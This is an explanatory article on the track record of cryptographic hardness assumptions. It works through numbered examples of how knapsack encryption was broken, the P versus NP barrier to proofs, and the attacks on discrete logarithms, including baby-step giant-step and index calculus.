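# The track record of cryptographic hardness assumptions

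## What a hardness assumption claims and what counts as a break

Cryptography aims to keep information secret and detect forgery when an adversary can read or alter network traffic. A few of its methods are secure no matter how much computing power the adversary has. The one-time pad, for instance, combines each message with a fresh random key of the same length, and an eavesdropper without the key learns only the message's length. But the sender and receiver must share all that key material beforehand, which is impractical for most purposes. Modern cryptography works with short keys and even lets two strangers agree on a secret over a public channel, but it relies on hardness assumptions. A hardness assumption is the unproved claim that no feasible algorithm can solve a stated problem, on instances drawn in a stated way, with more than a negligible chance of success. An instance is one specific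 input to the problem, such as a number to factor.

The best-known example is RSA, a public-key system from 1977. An RSA user publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages, and keeps a private key for decrypting them. The public key contains a large number N, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key. RSA's security therefore depends on how hard it is to factor very large numbers, as Zaaiman explains in *When silicon got serious about security* (2026).

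### The four parts of the claim

A complete hardness assumption specifies the problem, the distribution of instances, the key size, and the attacker's machine and time, while "factoring is hard" gives only the problem. For RSA, a complete assumption might be that no classical computer can find two random 1,024-bit primes from their product within 2^100 operations, except with a chance too small to matter. Changing any of these details produces a different claim, which may be false even if the original is true.

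Testing whether a number N is prime and finding its factors are related but different problems, and for a long time nobody had proved that either was easy. In 2002 three computer scientists at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur published a fast method for testing primality, as MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) recounts. A computer can therefore establish quickly that a number has factors without finding them.

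The distribution of the numbers to be factored matters just as much. Half of all 2,048-bit numbers are even, so finding one factor of a random one is often trivial. A product of two large primes can also be easy to factor if the primes are close together. For example, the first whole number above the square root of N = 8,051 is 90, and 90² − 8,051 = 49 = 7², so N = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97. This method works on a number of any length if its two primes are close enough, which is why RSA software has to choose them independently.

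The number 8,051 is far too small for real use, and Zaaiman notes that old key sizes became breakable as attackers improved. The clearest case is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a US cipher from 1977 that used 56-bit keys and did not rely on factoring. In 1998 a purpose-built machine called Deep Crack found a DES key by trying possible keys until one worked. This refuted the claim that 56-bit keys were long enough, but the design itself had held up well. It even included an unannounced defence against a form of attack that became public only around 1990.

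The last part of a hardness assumption is the attacker. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could factor numbers in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input length. This refuted the assumption that factoring is hard for quantum computers, but not that it is hard for classical ones. Zaaiman (2026) argues in *The fortress that wasn't* that from then on cryptographers had to judge their systems against possible future machines as well as existing ones. The attacker's time also includes years of waiting, since an eavesdropper can store encrypted data now and try to decrypt it when a better machine exists.

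### Hard instances, reductions and trapdoors

A problem has worst-case hardness if at least some of its instances are hard, and average-case hardness if instances drawn at random from a given distribution are hard. Cryptography needs average-case hardness because key generators draw keys at random, and hard keys don't protect users if the generator almost never produces one.

For some problems, random instances are about as hard as the hardest ones. One example is the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find the exponent x given g and h = g^x in a fixed group (a set with a multiplication rule). Suppose an algorithm solves this for random h but fails on a particular h. Multiplying that h by g^r, for a random r, gives a random element with logarithm x + r. The algorithm finds x + r, and subtracting r gives x. If the algorithm fails, it can be run again with another r. In a fixed group,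 then, either nearly all discrete logarithms are hard or none is. Nobody knows a comparable argument for factoring.

This argument is an example of a reduction, a proof that any solver for problem Q can be turned into a solver for problem P, so Q is at least as hard as P. A security proof is usually a reduction in which Q is breaking the scheme and P is the problem assumed to be hard. Such proofs are only as good as their assumptions, as Goldwasser and Kalai stress in *Cryptographic Assumptions* (2015). The direction of a reduction is easy to get wrong. A fast factoring algorithm would break RSA, but nobody has proved the converse, that every successful attack on RSA yields a way to factor. In principle, RSA could be broken even if factoring stayed hard.

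Public-key encryption also needs a trapdoor, which is secret information that makes an otherwise hard problem easy for its owner. In RSA, the trapdoor is the pair of primes. To create a trapdoor, a designer has to build instances with hidden structure, which an attacker can look for. Shared-key ciphers such as DES need no trapdoor, so their designers have more freedom.

### Why nobody has a proof

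P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Decryption is in NP, since anyone can check a proposed message by encrypting it and comparing the result with the ciphertext. Nobody has proved whether P equals NP, and there is a $1 million prize for doing so. A proof of almost any useful hardness assumption would settle the question.

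The argument uses one-way functions, which are easy to compute on every input but hard to invert when the input was chosen at random. If factoring is hard for random products of two primes, then multiplying two primes is such a function. Now suppose that P equals NP, and that an attacker holds a value y = f(x) for some secret x of n bits. The attacker asks whether any input beginning with 0 gives y. Computing f is enough to check a proposed input, so the question is in NP, and because P equals NP, a fast algorithm answers it. The attacker sets the first bit accordingly, asks the same about the second, and after n questions has a complete input that gives y. This procedure inverts any function that is easy to compute, so if P equals NP, one-way functions don't exist. A proof that one exists would therefore also prove that P differs from NP, which nobody has done.

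A proof that P differs from NP would not be enough for cryptography, because it would concern only the worst case. Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* (2022) describes five possible worlds that Russell Impagliazzo set out in 1995. In Algorithmica, P equals NP, so the proof would rule out only this world. In Heuristica the classes differ, but hard instances are so rare that random ones are easy. Pessiland has hard random instances but no one-way functions, because nobody can produce a hard instance together with its solution. Minicrypt has one-way functions, and with them shared-key encryption, but no public-key encryption. Only Cryptomania has both kinds of encryption.

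A proof that P equals NP would not necessarily end encryption in practice. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, notes that the consequences would depend on how efficient the resulting algorithms were. An algorithm that takes n^100 steps runs in polynomial time, but for n = 1,000 it needs 10^300 steps.

The closest thing to progress is a paper Anthropic published in November 2026, with one of its Claude models as the author, that claims to prove Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The conjecture concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to evaluate certain polynomials. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, the proof had passed automated checks in the proof language Lean, but Anthropic said no human mathematician had checked it. Even if the proof holds, P versus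 NP and every hardness assumption in use remain open.

### Growth rates and security levels

Without proofs, cryptographers measure a problem's hardness by the best attack they know. They do this in two ways, and much confusion about "breaks" comes from mixing them up.

Asymptotic analysis describes how an attack's running time grows with the input size n. The table gives one example of each of the four most important growth rates.

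| Growth rate | Example | Operations at n = 1,000 | Operations at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | n^3 | 10^9 (about 2^30) | 10^18 (about 2^60) |
| Quasi-polynomial | n^(log2 n) | 8 × 10^29 (about 2^99) | about 2^397 |
| Subexponential | 2^(√n) | 3 × 10^9 (about 2^32) | 2^1,000 |
| Exponential | 2^n | 10^301 (2^1,000) | 2^1,000,000 |

The rows are ordered from slow to fast growth, but at n = 1,000 the quasi-polynomial attack is far slower than the subexponential one. The two curves cross at n = 65,536, where both equal 2^256, and the quasi-polynomial attack is faster only above that size. With other constants, the curves could cross almost anywhere.

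The concrete approach fixes a key size and counts the operations needed for an attack. The security level is the base-2 logarithm of that count for the best known attack, so 128 bits means about 2^128 operations. A machine performing 10^18 operations a second, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputers, would take about ten trillion years to do that many. It would get through 2^64 operations in 18 seconds and 2^56, the number of DES keys, in less than a tenth of a second. The security level of a good shared-key cipher equals its key length, because the best attack is to try every key. But standard estimates give a 2,048-bit RSA key a level of only about 112 bits, because factoring algorithms are far faster than exhaustive search.

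### What an attack hits

An attack can target the problem, the scheme or the software. An attack on the problem, such as a fast factoring algorithm, endangers everything that relies on that problem. An attack on a scheme exploits something particular to that construction and may leave the general problem as hard as before. Knapsack encryption in the early 1980s and the isogeny scheme SIKE in 2022 were both broken by attacks on the scheme.

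HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme under review at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a recent example. HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that an AI system working with a human researcher had found a symmetry in HAWK's lattices that makes the key easier to find. According to CyberScoop, the discovery halves HAWK's effective key strength. The symmetry is specific to the family of lattices that HAWK's designers chose, so the discovery does not weaken the general problem of which HAWK uses a special case.

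Software faults, such as a coding error or a program whose running time leaks bits of the key, don't belong in the track record of a hardness assumption. A programmer can repair them without touching the mathematics, and they are no evidence about whether a problem is hard. They do, however, cause most real intrusions. *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*, an article in Infosecurity Magazine, quotes a security expert who says that attackers rarely bother with the cryptography, even when it is bad, and attack the implementation instead.

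### A scale of damage

Attacks on problems and schemes range from the academic to the fatal.

| Step | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|
| Better attack on a reduced version | Progress against a deliberately simplified scheme; the full one keeps its security level |
| Loss of a few bits | A somewhat cheaper attack, still far out of reach |
| Asymptotic attack, useless at real sizes | A better growth rate that pays off only for inputs nobody uses |
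| Weakening that forces larger keys | A lower security level, which users can restore at some cost |
| Total break | Keys or messages at practical cost, for every proposed key size |

Researchers attack reduced versions of a scheme to see how much margin the full scheme has. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the successor of DES, scrambles data in ten or more rounds, and in July 2026 Anthropic reported an improved attack on a version with fewer rounds. Systems in use were unaffected, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). A loss of a few bits of security does affect the full scheme, but a drop from 128 bits to 125 makes an attack only eight times faster, so one that would have taken ten trillion years would still take a little over one trillion.

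Asymptotic attacks cause the most alarm for the least effect, and the claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is an extreme example. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the hypothesis, which states that for some constant ε > 0 no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(εn) steps. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved it. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reported that Impagliazzo and Paturi had begun helping to organise an independent review. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) already treats the hypothesis as false, and gives the exponent of the new running time as a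 constant times n · log log n / √(log n).

That exponent grows more slowly than n, which is all a refutation requires. With base-2 logarithms and the constant set to 1, the factor multiplying n is about 1.05 at n = 1,000, which saves nothing, and it does not fall to one tenth until n is around 2^20,000. The real constants are worse. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improves the algorithm and estimates that even then it overtakes the best older ones for general 3-SAT only beyond about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. Brunner and colleagues show that a slightly weaker conjecture from 1990 survives and supports many of the same conclusions with slightly smaller exponents. It states that no algorithm for satisfiability runs in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps on inputs of length L for any constant ε > 0. The refuted claim was about how worst-case running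 time grows, so refuting it made no encryption key easier to find.

The quantum attack on certain lattice problems that Anthropic published on 30 November 2026 belongs on the same step for now. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, a panel of 21 cryptographers found that, at the key sizes in NIST's standards, the new method would need far more computation than older attacks, which are themselves impractical. The Tech Portal reports the panel's estimate of that computation as a number of at least 302 digits, or about 2^1,000. The panel also expects improvements, which could move the attack down the table.

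HAWK suffered a weakening. Halving a scheme's security level is much more serious than halving the work an attack requires. If the level drops from 128 bits to 64, the time needed to break the scheme on the machine described above falls from trillions of years to seconds. CyberScoop reports that doubling HAWK's key sizes would restore the old level, but by Anthropic's account this would also remove much of the scheme's appeal. A weakening can therefore rule out a candidate valued mainly for its small keys, even when larger keys would restore its security.

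Larger keys cannot fix a total break, because the attacker can already break every key size that anyone would be willing to use. For hash functions, which condense a file into a short fingerprint and have no key to recover, the equivalent is a practical way to produce two inputs with the same fingerprint. Xiaoyun Wang and three colleagues announced one for the widely used function MD5 in August 2004, and Zaaiman reports that their attack took one hour on an IBM cluster.

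## Why knapsack encryption failed although its problem is hard

Knapsack encryption and RSA were the first two public-key systems. Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published the knapsack scheme in 1978, and by 1984 cryptanalysts had broken both its basic and its strengthened version. Yet nobody has found a fast general algorithm for subset sum, the problem the scheme relied on.

### Subset sum and the search for a trapdoor

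An instance of subset sum consists of n positive whole numbers, called weights, and a target. Solving it means finding a subset of the weights that adds up to the target, like filling a knapsack exactly with items of given sizes. The decision form asks only whether such a subset exists. Odlyzko points out in *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems* that anyone who can answer this question quickly can also find the subset, by determining one weight at a time whether to include it.

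The decision form is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in NP. Trying every subset takes about 2^n steps. A better method splits the weights into two halves. It lists the 2^(n/2) possible sums of the first half, then lists the target minus each possible sum of the second half, and looks for a number that appears in both lists. With 100 weights, each list has 2^50 entries, far more than any computer of the 1970s could store.

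Whitfield Diffie, Hellman's collaborator at Stanford, had been looking for one-way functions. He recalls in *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography* that he picked the knapsack problem from a textbook chapter on NP-complete problems. To encrypt with it, a sender writes the message as n bits, adds up the public weights at the positions where the message has a 1, and transmits the sum. To recover the message, the intended receiver has to solve the same subset-sum instance as an eavesdropper. In 1976 Merkle began looking for a trapdoor that would spare the receiver this work.

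### The Merkle–Hellman scheme with numbers

The knapsack problem is easy for some lists of weights, such as superincreasing lists, in which each weight is larger than the sum of all the earlier ones. Stamp's *Lattice Reduction Attack on the Knapsack* uses the list 2, 3, 7, 14, 30, 57, 120, 251. The subset that adds up to 193 can be found by checking the weights from largest to smallest. 251 is too big. 120 fits, and it must be in the subset because the smaller weights add up to only 113. That leaves 73, and by the same reasoning the subset also includes 57, 14 and 2.

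Merkle and Hellman proposed keeping such a list private and publishing a disguised version. The receiver picks a modulus larger than the sum of the private weights and a multiplier that shares no factor with the modulus. Here the sum is 484, the modulus is 491 and the multiplier is 41. The receiver multiplies each private weight by 41 and keeps the remainder after division by 491. For example, 14 × 41 = 574, which leaves 83. The public weights are 82, 123, 287, 83, 248, 373, 10 and 471, which are no longer superincreasing.

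To send 10010110, the sender adds the first, fourth, sixth and seventh public weights and gets 82 + 83 + 373 + 10 = 548. Multiplying by 12 undoes the multiplication by 41, because 12 × 41 = 492, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 491. The receiver therefore multiplies 548 by 12 to get 6,576, which leaves a remainder of 193. This must be the sum of the corresponding private weights, since all the private weights together total less than 491. The receiver finds 193 = 2 + 14 + 57 + 120 as above and reads off the message.

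For real use, Merkle and Hellman recommended 100 weights and a 202-bit modulus. The private weights ranged from 100 bits to 199 bits. According to Odlyzko, the scheme could run more than 100 times faster than RSA with a 500-bit modulus. Its public key took about 20,000 bits, compared with 1,000 for RSA, but this seemed acceptable.

### An early warning

Merkle and Hellman had invited attacks on simplified versions of their scheme, such as one in which the attacker knows the modulus. *On the Security of the Merkle-Hellman Cryptographic Scheme* (Shamir and Zippel, 1978) showed that such an attacker can break the basic scheme at the recommended sizes.

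To apply their method to the example, suppose the attacker knows the modulus, 491, and guesses that 82 and 123 disguise the two smallest private weights. Dividing 82 by 123 modulo 491 cancels the unknown multiplier and gives 328, so the smallest private weight is 328 times the second smallest, modulo 491. Trying 1, 2 and 3 for the second smallest gives 328, 165 and 2 for the smallest. Only the last result is small, so the two private weights are probably 2 and 3, and the multiplier is 82 / 2 = 41. A real key has about 2^101 candidates, but a classical method for approximating fractions finds the right one quickly.

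Shamir and Zippel thought the full scheme, with its secret modulus, resisted this attack. However, the attack used only the two smallest private weights, and they warned that it seemed dangerous to assume nobody could extend it to three or more.

### How Shamir's attack works

In 1982 Adi Shamir announced an attack on the basic Merkle-Hellman cryptosystem that does not require knowing the modulus. Shamir (1983), in *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Breaking the Basic Merkle-Hellman Cryptosystem*, describes the scheme's security as a major open problem since 1976.

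The attack starts from a trace that the secret numbers leave in the public weights. Let b be a private weight and a its public version. Multiplying a by 12 gives b plus some whole multiple k of 491, so 12a − 491k = b. Dividing by 491a gives

12/491 − k/a = b/(491a).

If b is small, the right-hand side is tiny, and k/a nearly equals the secret ratio 12/491, which is about 0.02444.

| Private weight b | Public weight a | 12 × a | k/a |
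|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | 2 × 491 + 2 | 0.02439 |
| 3 | 123 | 3 × 491 + 3 | 0.02439 |
| 7 | 287 | 7 × 491 + 7 | 0.02439 |
| 14 | 83 | 2 × 491 + 14 | 0.02410 |
| 30 | 248 | 6 × 491 + 30 | 0.02419 |
| 57 | 373 | 9 × 491 + 57 | 0.02413 |
| 120 | 10 | 0 × 491 + 120 | 0 |
| 251 | 471 | 11 × 491 + 251 | 0.02335 |

The attacker sees only the second column. But the fractions k/a for the smallest private weights all lie close to the same secret ratio, and so to each other. For two such weights, with public versions a₁ and a₂, the products k₂a₁ and k₁a₂ are therefore almost equal. At the recommended size, the products are about 400 bits long, but their difference is only about 100 bits long. Suitable values of k would almost never exist for random public weights, but they do for a Merkle–Hellman key, and four or five weights usually determine them uniquely.

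The attacker must next find these values, which means finding whole numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. This problem, called integer programming, is NP-complete in general, but H. W. Lenstra had recently found an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of unknowns. Shamir noticed that his attack needs only a few unknowns, however many weights the key has. The receiver publishes the weights in shuffled order, so the attacker doesn't know which ones disguise the smallest private weights. But there are only about n^5 ways to choose five of the n weights, so the attacker can try them all in polynomial time.

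The attacker now knows the secret ratio approximately and looks for a nearby fraction, not necessarily the original, that turns the public weights into a superincreasing list. In the example, any fraction strictly between 1/41 and 11/450 works, such as 13/532. Multiplying the public weights by 13 modulo 532 gives 2, 3, 7, 15, 32, 61, 130 and 271, a superincreasing list with a sum of 521. The same multiplication turns the ciphertext 548 into 208 = 2 + 15 + 61 + 130, so the attacker recovers the message 10010110 without the receiver's original key.

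Shamir's analysis relied on a plausible but unproved hypothesis. Lagarias removed it in *Performance Analysis of Shamir's Attack on the Basic Merkle-Hellman Knapsack Cryptosystem*. He considered keys with n weights and a fixed ratio of ciphertext length to message length, and proved that a version of the attack fails on at most a fraction C/n of them, where C is a constant. Adding more weights therefore makes the attack more reliable. A designer could slow the attack by making ciphertexts much longer than messages, which increases the number of unknowns, but the scheme would lose much of its efficiency.

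Shamir used Lenstra's algorithm to solve only the special knapsack instances that Merkle and Hellman's method produces. In August 1982 *Scientific American* reported that he had solved the knapsack problem itself, an error Lenstra felt he had to correct in *Integer Programming and Cryptography*. Writing a general instance as an integer program takes one unknown for every weight, and with that many unknowns Lenstra's algorithm is slower than trying all 2^n subsets.

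Lenstra knew of no working implementation of his algorithm, but attackers could use simpler methods instead. Odlyzko notes that continued fractions, the classical method for approximating fractions, are enough at the standard key size. In 2025, Bi, Su and colleagues recovered whole messages at typical key sizes in under a second on a laptop (*A simple and efficient attack on the Merkle-Hellman knapsack cryptosystem*).

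### Lattice reduction and density

A second line of attack does not rely on how the designer made the key. Its main tool is the LLL algorithm, which Arjen Lenstra, H. W. Lenstra and László Lovász published in 1982. A basis of a lattice is a set of vectors whose whole-number combinations give all the lattice's points. LLL turns one basis into another with shorter vectors at angles closer to 90 degrees. It goes through the vectors in order and shortens each by subtracting whole-number multiples of the earlier ones. If swapping two consecutive vectors would clearly improve the basis, it swaps them and repeats. In n dimensions, LLL is guaranteed to find a vector at most 2^((n−1)/2) times as long as the shortest one in the lattice. In practice it usually does much better, and in low dimensions it generally finds the shortest vector.

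Jeffrey Lagarias and Andrew Odlyzko used LLL to solve subset-sum instances directly. Their lattice has one basis vector for each weight and one for the target. In the example, the first is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 82), the second is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 123), and so on. The last is eight zeros followed by −548. Adding the vectors for the right subset to the last vector makes the final entry zero and leaves the message in the other eight entries: (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0). This vector has length 2, while most vectors in the lattice are much longer. When Stamp ran LLL on this lattice, one of the nine vectors it returned contained the message.

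The message is more likely to be the shortest vector when the weights have low density, which is n divided by the length in bits of the largest weight. The weights are then long numbers, and small whole-number combinations of them rarely cancel out, so the lattice has few other short vectors. Lagarias and Odlyzko proved that for most random lists of weights with density below 0.6463, the message vector is the shortest nonzero vector in the lattice. In 1992 Matthijs Coster, Odlyzko and four colleagues raised this bound to 0.9408 by replacing the zeros in the last basis vector with halves. This makes every entry of the solution 1/2 or −1/2 instead of 0 or 1. If half the message bits are 1, the squared length of the solution falls from n/2 to n/4, so fewer other vectors are as short.

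Merkle and Hellman's recommended keys have a density of about 0.5, well below both bounds. But the bounds assume that the attacker can find the shortest vector, and LLL doesn't guarantee this. Lagarias and Odlyzko's proof that the attack works on most lists using LLL requires weights of around n² bits, which means a density of about 1/n. Odlyzko still advised designers of knapsack schemes to assume that attackers could find shortest vectors, since the algorithms were improving quickly. Finding shortest vectors in several hundred dimensions is still very hard, and modern lattice encryption relies on that difficulty.

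### Two attempts to save the idea

Merkle and Hellman had also proposed a stronger version that disguises the private weights several times, each time with a new modulus and multiplier. Shamir and Zippel had considered it safer, because their attack couldn't get past the last disguise. But each modulus has to exceed the sum of the weights from the previous round, so every extra round makes the weights longer and lowers the density.

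The extra rounds don't remove the trace that Shamir had used, either. In *Knapsack Public Key Cryptosystems and Diophantine Approximation*, Lagarias looked at the ratios between a few public weights. For random weights, fractions with one common, fairly small denominator very rarely approximate all these ratios unusually well. Lagarias showed that such fractions exist for almost all disguised keys, no matter how many rounds the designer used, but he could use them to decrypt only for two rounds. Ernest Brickell broke the version with any number of rounds in 1984.

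That same year, *A Knapsack-Type Public Key Cryptosystem Based on Arithmetic in Finite Fields*, by Benny Chor and RSA co-inventor Ronald Rivest, described a scheme with no superincreasing list to hide. The scheme uses a finite field, which is a finite number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The field in the main example has 197^24 elements, written as polynomials in a symbol t with coefficients modulo 197. The receiver chooses an element g whose powers include every nonzero element. For each integer α from 0 to 196, the receiver computes the exponent to which g must be raised to give t + α. The receiver then shuffles these 197 exponents and adds a secret constant to each to produce the public weights.

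Each message corresponds to a choice of exactly 24 weights, which the sender adds. The receiver removes the constant from the sum and raises g to the result. Because adding exponents multiplies powers of g, this gives the product of 24 factors of the form t + α. The receiver then factors this polynomial to find which weights the sender chose.

The density of this key is about 1.08, above the range of the lattice attacks. Odlyzko tested the original lattice attack on a smaller key with 103 weights and a density of 1.271. LLL failed to find the message even when the sum contained only five weights. Chor and Rivest estimated that the best general attack on their main example would take more than 2^58 operations, but they still urged readers to look for weaknesses.

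In 1998 Serge Vaudenay found an attack that recovers secret keys at all the sizes Chor and Rivest had suggested. It exploits smaller fields inside the large one, which a field with 197^24 elements contains because 24 has many divisors. Chor and Rivest had favoured exponents like 24 because having many divisors also makes 197^24 − 1 split into fairly small prime factors, which lets the receiver compute the exponents needed to generate a key in a few hours.

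### Why NP-hardness did not protect the keys

NP-completeness concerns only the worst case, and the hard instances of subset sum may never occur as keys. They hardly could with Merkle and Hellman's method, because it produces only a tiny fraction of the possible lists. Lagarias counted the superincreasing lists whose sum lies below a given modulus. His count implies that fewer than one in 2^4,500 of all lists of 100 numbers of up to 202 bits is a basic Merkle–Hellman key, so the scheme would be no safer even if every other list were hard.

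There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that breaking an encryption scheme could be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Odlyzko cites a 1979 result by Gilles Brassard, which works roughly as follows. Someone who knows an encrypted message can prove whether its first bit is 0 or 1 by revealing the message, which anyone can check against the ciphertext. In subset sum, a subset with the right sum proves that a solution exists, but nobody knows a short proof that works whenever there is none. If breaking the scheme were NP-hard, every problem in NP would have short proofs that no solution exists, which most theorists think is false. Breaking the scheme is therefore probably easier than solving subset sum in general.

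Before he found his attack, Shamir concluded in *The Cryptographic Security of Compact Knapsacks* that, under certain assumptions, finding the trapdoor in a Merkle–Hellman key is as hard as solving general knapsack problems. His later attack finds a working trapdoor in polynomial time. Where the two results cover the same keys, either one of those assumptions is false or general knapsack problems are easy, and a false assumption is much more likely.

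Subset sum seems to be hard not only in the worst case but also for random instances with density close to 1. Instances with much lower density are vulnerable to lattice attacks, and those with much higher density have so many solutions that finding one becomes easier. Near density 1, every published algorithm still takes exponential time. By 2011 researchers had reduced the running time for n weights from about 2^(n/2) steps to about 2^(0.291n), which is still around 2^145 steps for 500 weights.

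This is a good reason to trust random subset sum as a one-way function. In 1989 Russell Impagliazzo and Moni Naor used it to build pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random key into a long random-looking string, and a kind of hash function. Neither needs a trapdoor, so the weights can be truly random. If random subset sum is hard, then of Impagliazzo's five worlds we are at least in Minicrypt, where shared-key encryption exists. That doesn't make Merkle and Hellman's public-key scheme secure, because its weights aren't random.

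To use random subset sum for public-key encryption, a designer has to show that the trapdoor doesn't make the public key easier to attack than random weights. Vadim Lyubashevsky, Adriana Palacio and Gil Segev did this for a new scheme in 2010. They proved that anyone who can learn anything about its messages can also solve random subset-sum instances. But the instances in their proof have a density of only about 1/log n, so the scheme relies on a stronger assumption than hardness near density 1.

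## Why discrete logarithms are easy in some groups and hard in others

Merkle and Hellman's scheme failed because of how they generated its keys. Discrete logarithms carry much less of that risk, since random instances in a fixed group are about as hard as the worst ones. But their difficulty depends on the group. In some groups a logarithm can be found with a single division, while in others the best attack known to work at real key sizes dates from 1978.

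### The problem and the key exchange built on it

A small example is the group of numbers from 1 to 106 under multiplication modulo the prime 107, with g = 2. The powers of 2 begin 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and then 21, because 128 leaves a remainder of 21 when divided by 107. They run through all 106 numbers in no obvious order before returning to 1. The discrete logarithm of 85 is 76, because 2^76 leaves a remainder of 85. Computing 85 from 76 takes eight multiplications by repeated squaring. The obvious way to recover 76 from 85 is to list the powers of 2 until 85 appears.

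In 1976 Diffie and Hellman used this imbalance to let two strangers agree on a key in public:

1. Alice picks a secret exponent a and sends Bob g^a.
2. Bob picks a secret exponent b and sends Alice g^b.
3. Each raises the number they received to their own secret exponent, and both get g^(ab).

If Alice picks the exponent 76 and Bob picks 13, she sends 85, he sends 60, and both compute the key 9. An eavesdropper who can compute discrete logarithms can find Alice's exponent from 85 and then compute the key. It is less clear whether breaking Diffie–Hellman requires computing discrete logarithms, because there might be a way to find g^(ab) without finding a or b. There is a similar uncertainty about RSA and factoring. *A Little Advice Suffices* (2026), a preprint from November, claims that breaking Diffie–Hellman is as hard as computing discrete logarithms, provided the reduction receives a short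 string of extra information.

### The square-root attack and Shoup's bound

Some attacks work in every group, and Galbraith (2012) devotes a textbook chapter to them. The simplest, baby-step giant-step, resembles the two-list method for subset sum. To solve 2^x = 85 modulo 107, the attacker writes x as 11i + j, with i and j between 0 and 10. The attacker tabulates 2^0 to 2^10, which gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 21, 42, 84 and 61, and then divides 85 by 2^11 repeatedly until a result appears in the table. The results are 77, 105, 7, 29, 59 and 61. Since 61 is 2^10 and took six divisions to reach, x = 6 × 11 + 10 = 76.

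In a group with N elements, this takes about √N steps and a table of about √N entries. In 1978 John Pollard removed the need for the table. His rho method walks through the group by a fixed rule that looks random, writing each element as a product of known powers of g and h. When the walk reaches the same element by two different routes, the two products give an equation for x. Such a repeat happens after about √N steps, and many computers can share the work.

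The attacker can find x faster if the group size N has only small prime factors. In the example, N = 106 = 2 × 53. Raising 85 to the 53rd power gives 1, which shows that x is even, and a separate search finds x modulo 53. The running time therefore depends on the largest prime factor of N, and designers choose groups where this prime is large.

*Lower Bounds for Discrete Logarithms and Related Problems* (Shoup, 1997) proved that no generic algorithm can find x from g and g^x in much fewer than √p steps in a group of prime order p. A generic algorithm can combine and compare group elements, but it doesn't use how they are written. Every element it computes has the form g^(u + vx) for known u and v, so it gets information about x only when two different expressions give the same element. Two such expressions agree for at most one value of x. After m steps there are about m²/2 pairs of expressions,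 so a match is possible for at most about m²/2 of the p possible values of x. The algorithm therefore needs around √p steps before it is likely to succeed.

Shoup's bound is a theorem that needs no unproved assumption, but it covers only attackers who ignore how elements are written. The powers of 4 modulo 107 form a group of 53 elements, with the same structure as the numbers from 0 to 52 under addition modulo 53. In the additive group, combining g with itself x times gives x·g, so anyone can find x by dividing by g modulo 53. The bound holds for both groups, but it doesn't cover this division, which relies on the elements being numbers. Any classical attack that takes fewer than about √p steps in a group of prime order p must exploit the representation.

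### Index calculus

Multiplication modulo a prime gives attackers something to exploit, because whole numbers factor into primes. Index calculus starts with a list of small primes, in this case 2, 3, 5 and 7. The attacker raises 2 to various powers and keeps the results that factor completely over the list:

- 2^7 gives 21 = 3 × 7
- 2^11 gives 15 = 3 × 5
- 2^54 gives 105 = 3 × 5 × 7

Logarithms turn products into sums, so these give three linear equations modulo 106: log 3 + log 7 = 7, log 3 + log 5 = 11 and log 3 + log 5 + log 7 = 54. Subtracting the second from the third gives log 7 = 43. Subtracting the first from the third gives log 5 = 47, and then log 3 = 7 − 43 = −36, which is 70 modulo 106.

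The attacker doesn't need the target, 85, until this step. It factors as 5 × 17, and 17 is not on the list. But doubling 85 gives 170, which is 63 modulo 107, and 63 = 3² × 7. The logarithm of 63 is 2 × 70 + 43 = 183, or 77 modulo 106. Subtracting 1 to undo the doubling gives 76, the same answer as before.

A longer list of primes makes it more likely that a number factors over it, but the attacker then needs more equations and has to solve a larger system. The best compromise usually leads to a running time between polynomial and exponential, for which cryptographers use the notation

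L(α) = exp(c · (ln Q)^α · (ln ln Q)^(1−α)).

Here Q is the size of the field and c is a constant. At α = 0 the formula gives a power of the input length, which is polynomial time. It rises to Q^c, which is exponential time, at α = 1. The table shows the formula's value for a 2,048-bit field with c = 1.

| α | Value at 2,048 bits | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^2,048 | Trying every exponent (generic attacks have c = 1/2) |
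| 1/2 | 2^146 | Basic index calculus |
| 1/3 | 2^61 | Number field sieve, function field sieve |
| 1/4 | 2^39 | Joux's 2013 algorithm for small characteristic |
| 0 | about 2^10 | Polynomial time |

The exponent depends mainly on the size of the numbers that have to factor. If they are about as large as Q, the best compromise gives a running time of L(1/2). The number field sieve, the leading method for large prime fields, uses numbers of size only L(2/3), which reduces the running time to L(1/3). The running time also depends on a constant, which is about 1.92 for the number field sieve and raises the 2^61 in the table to about 2^117.

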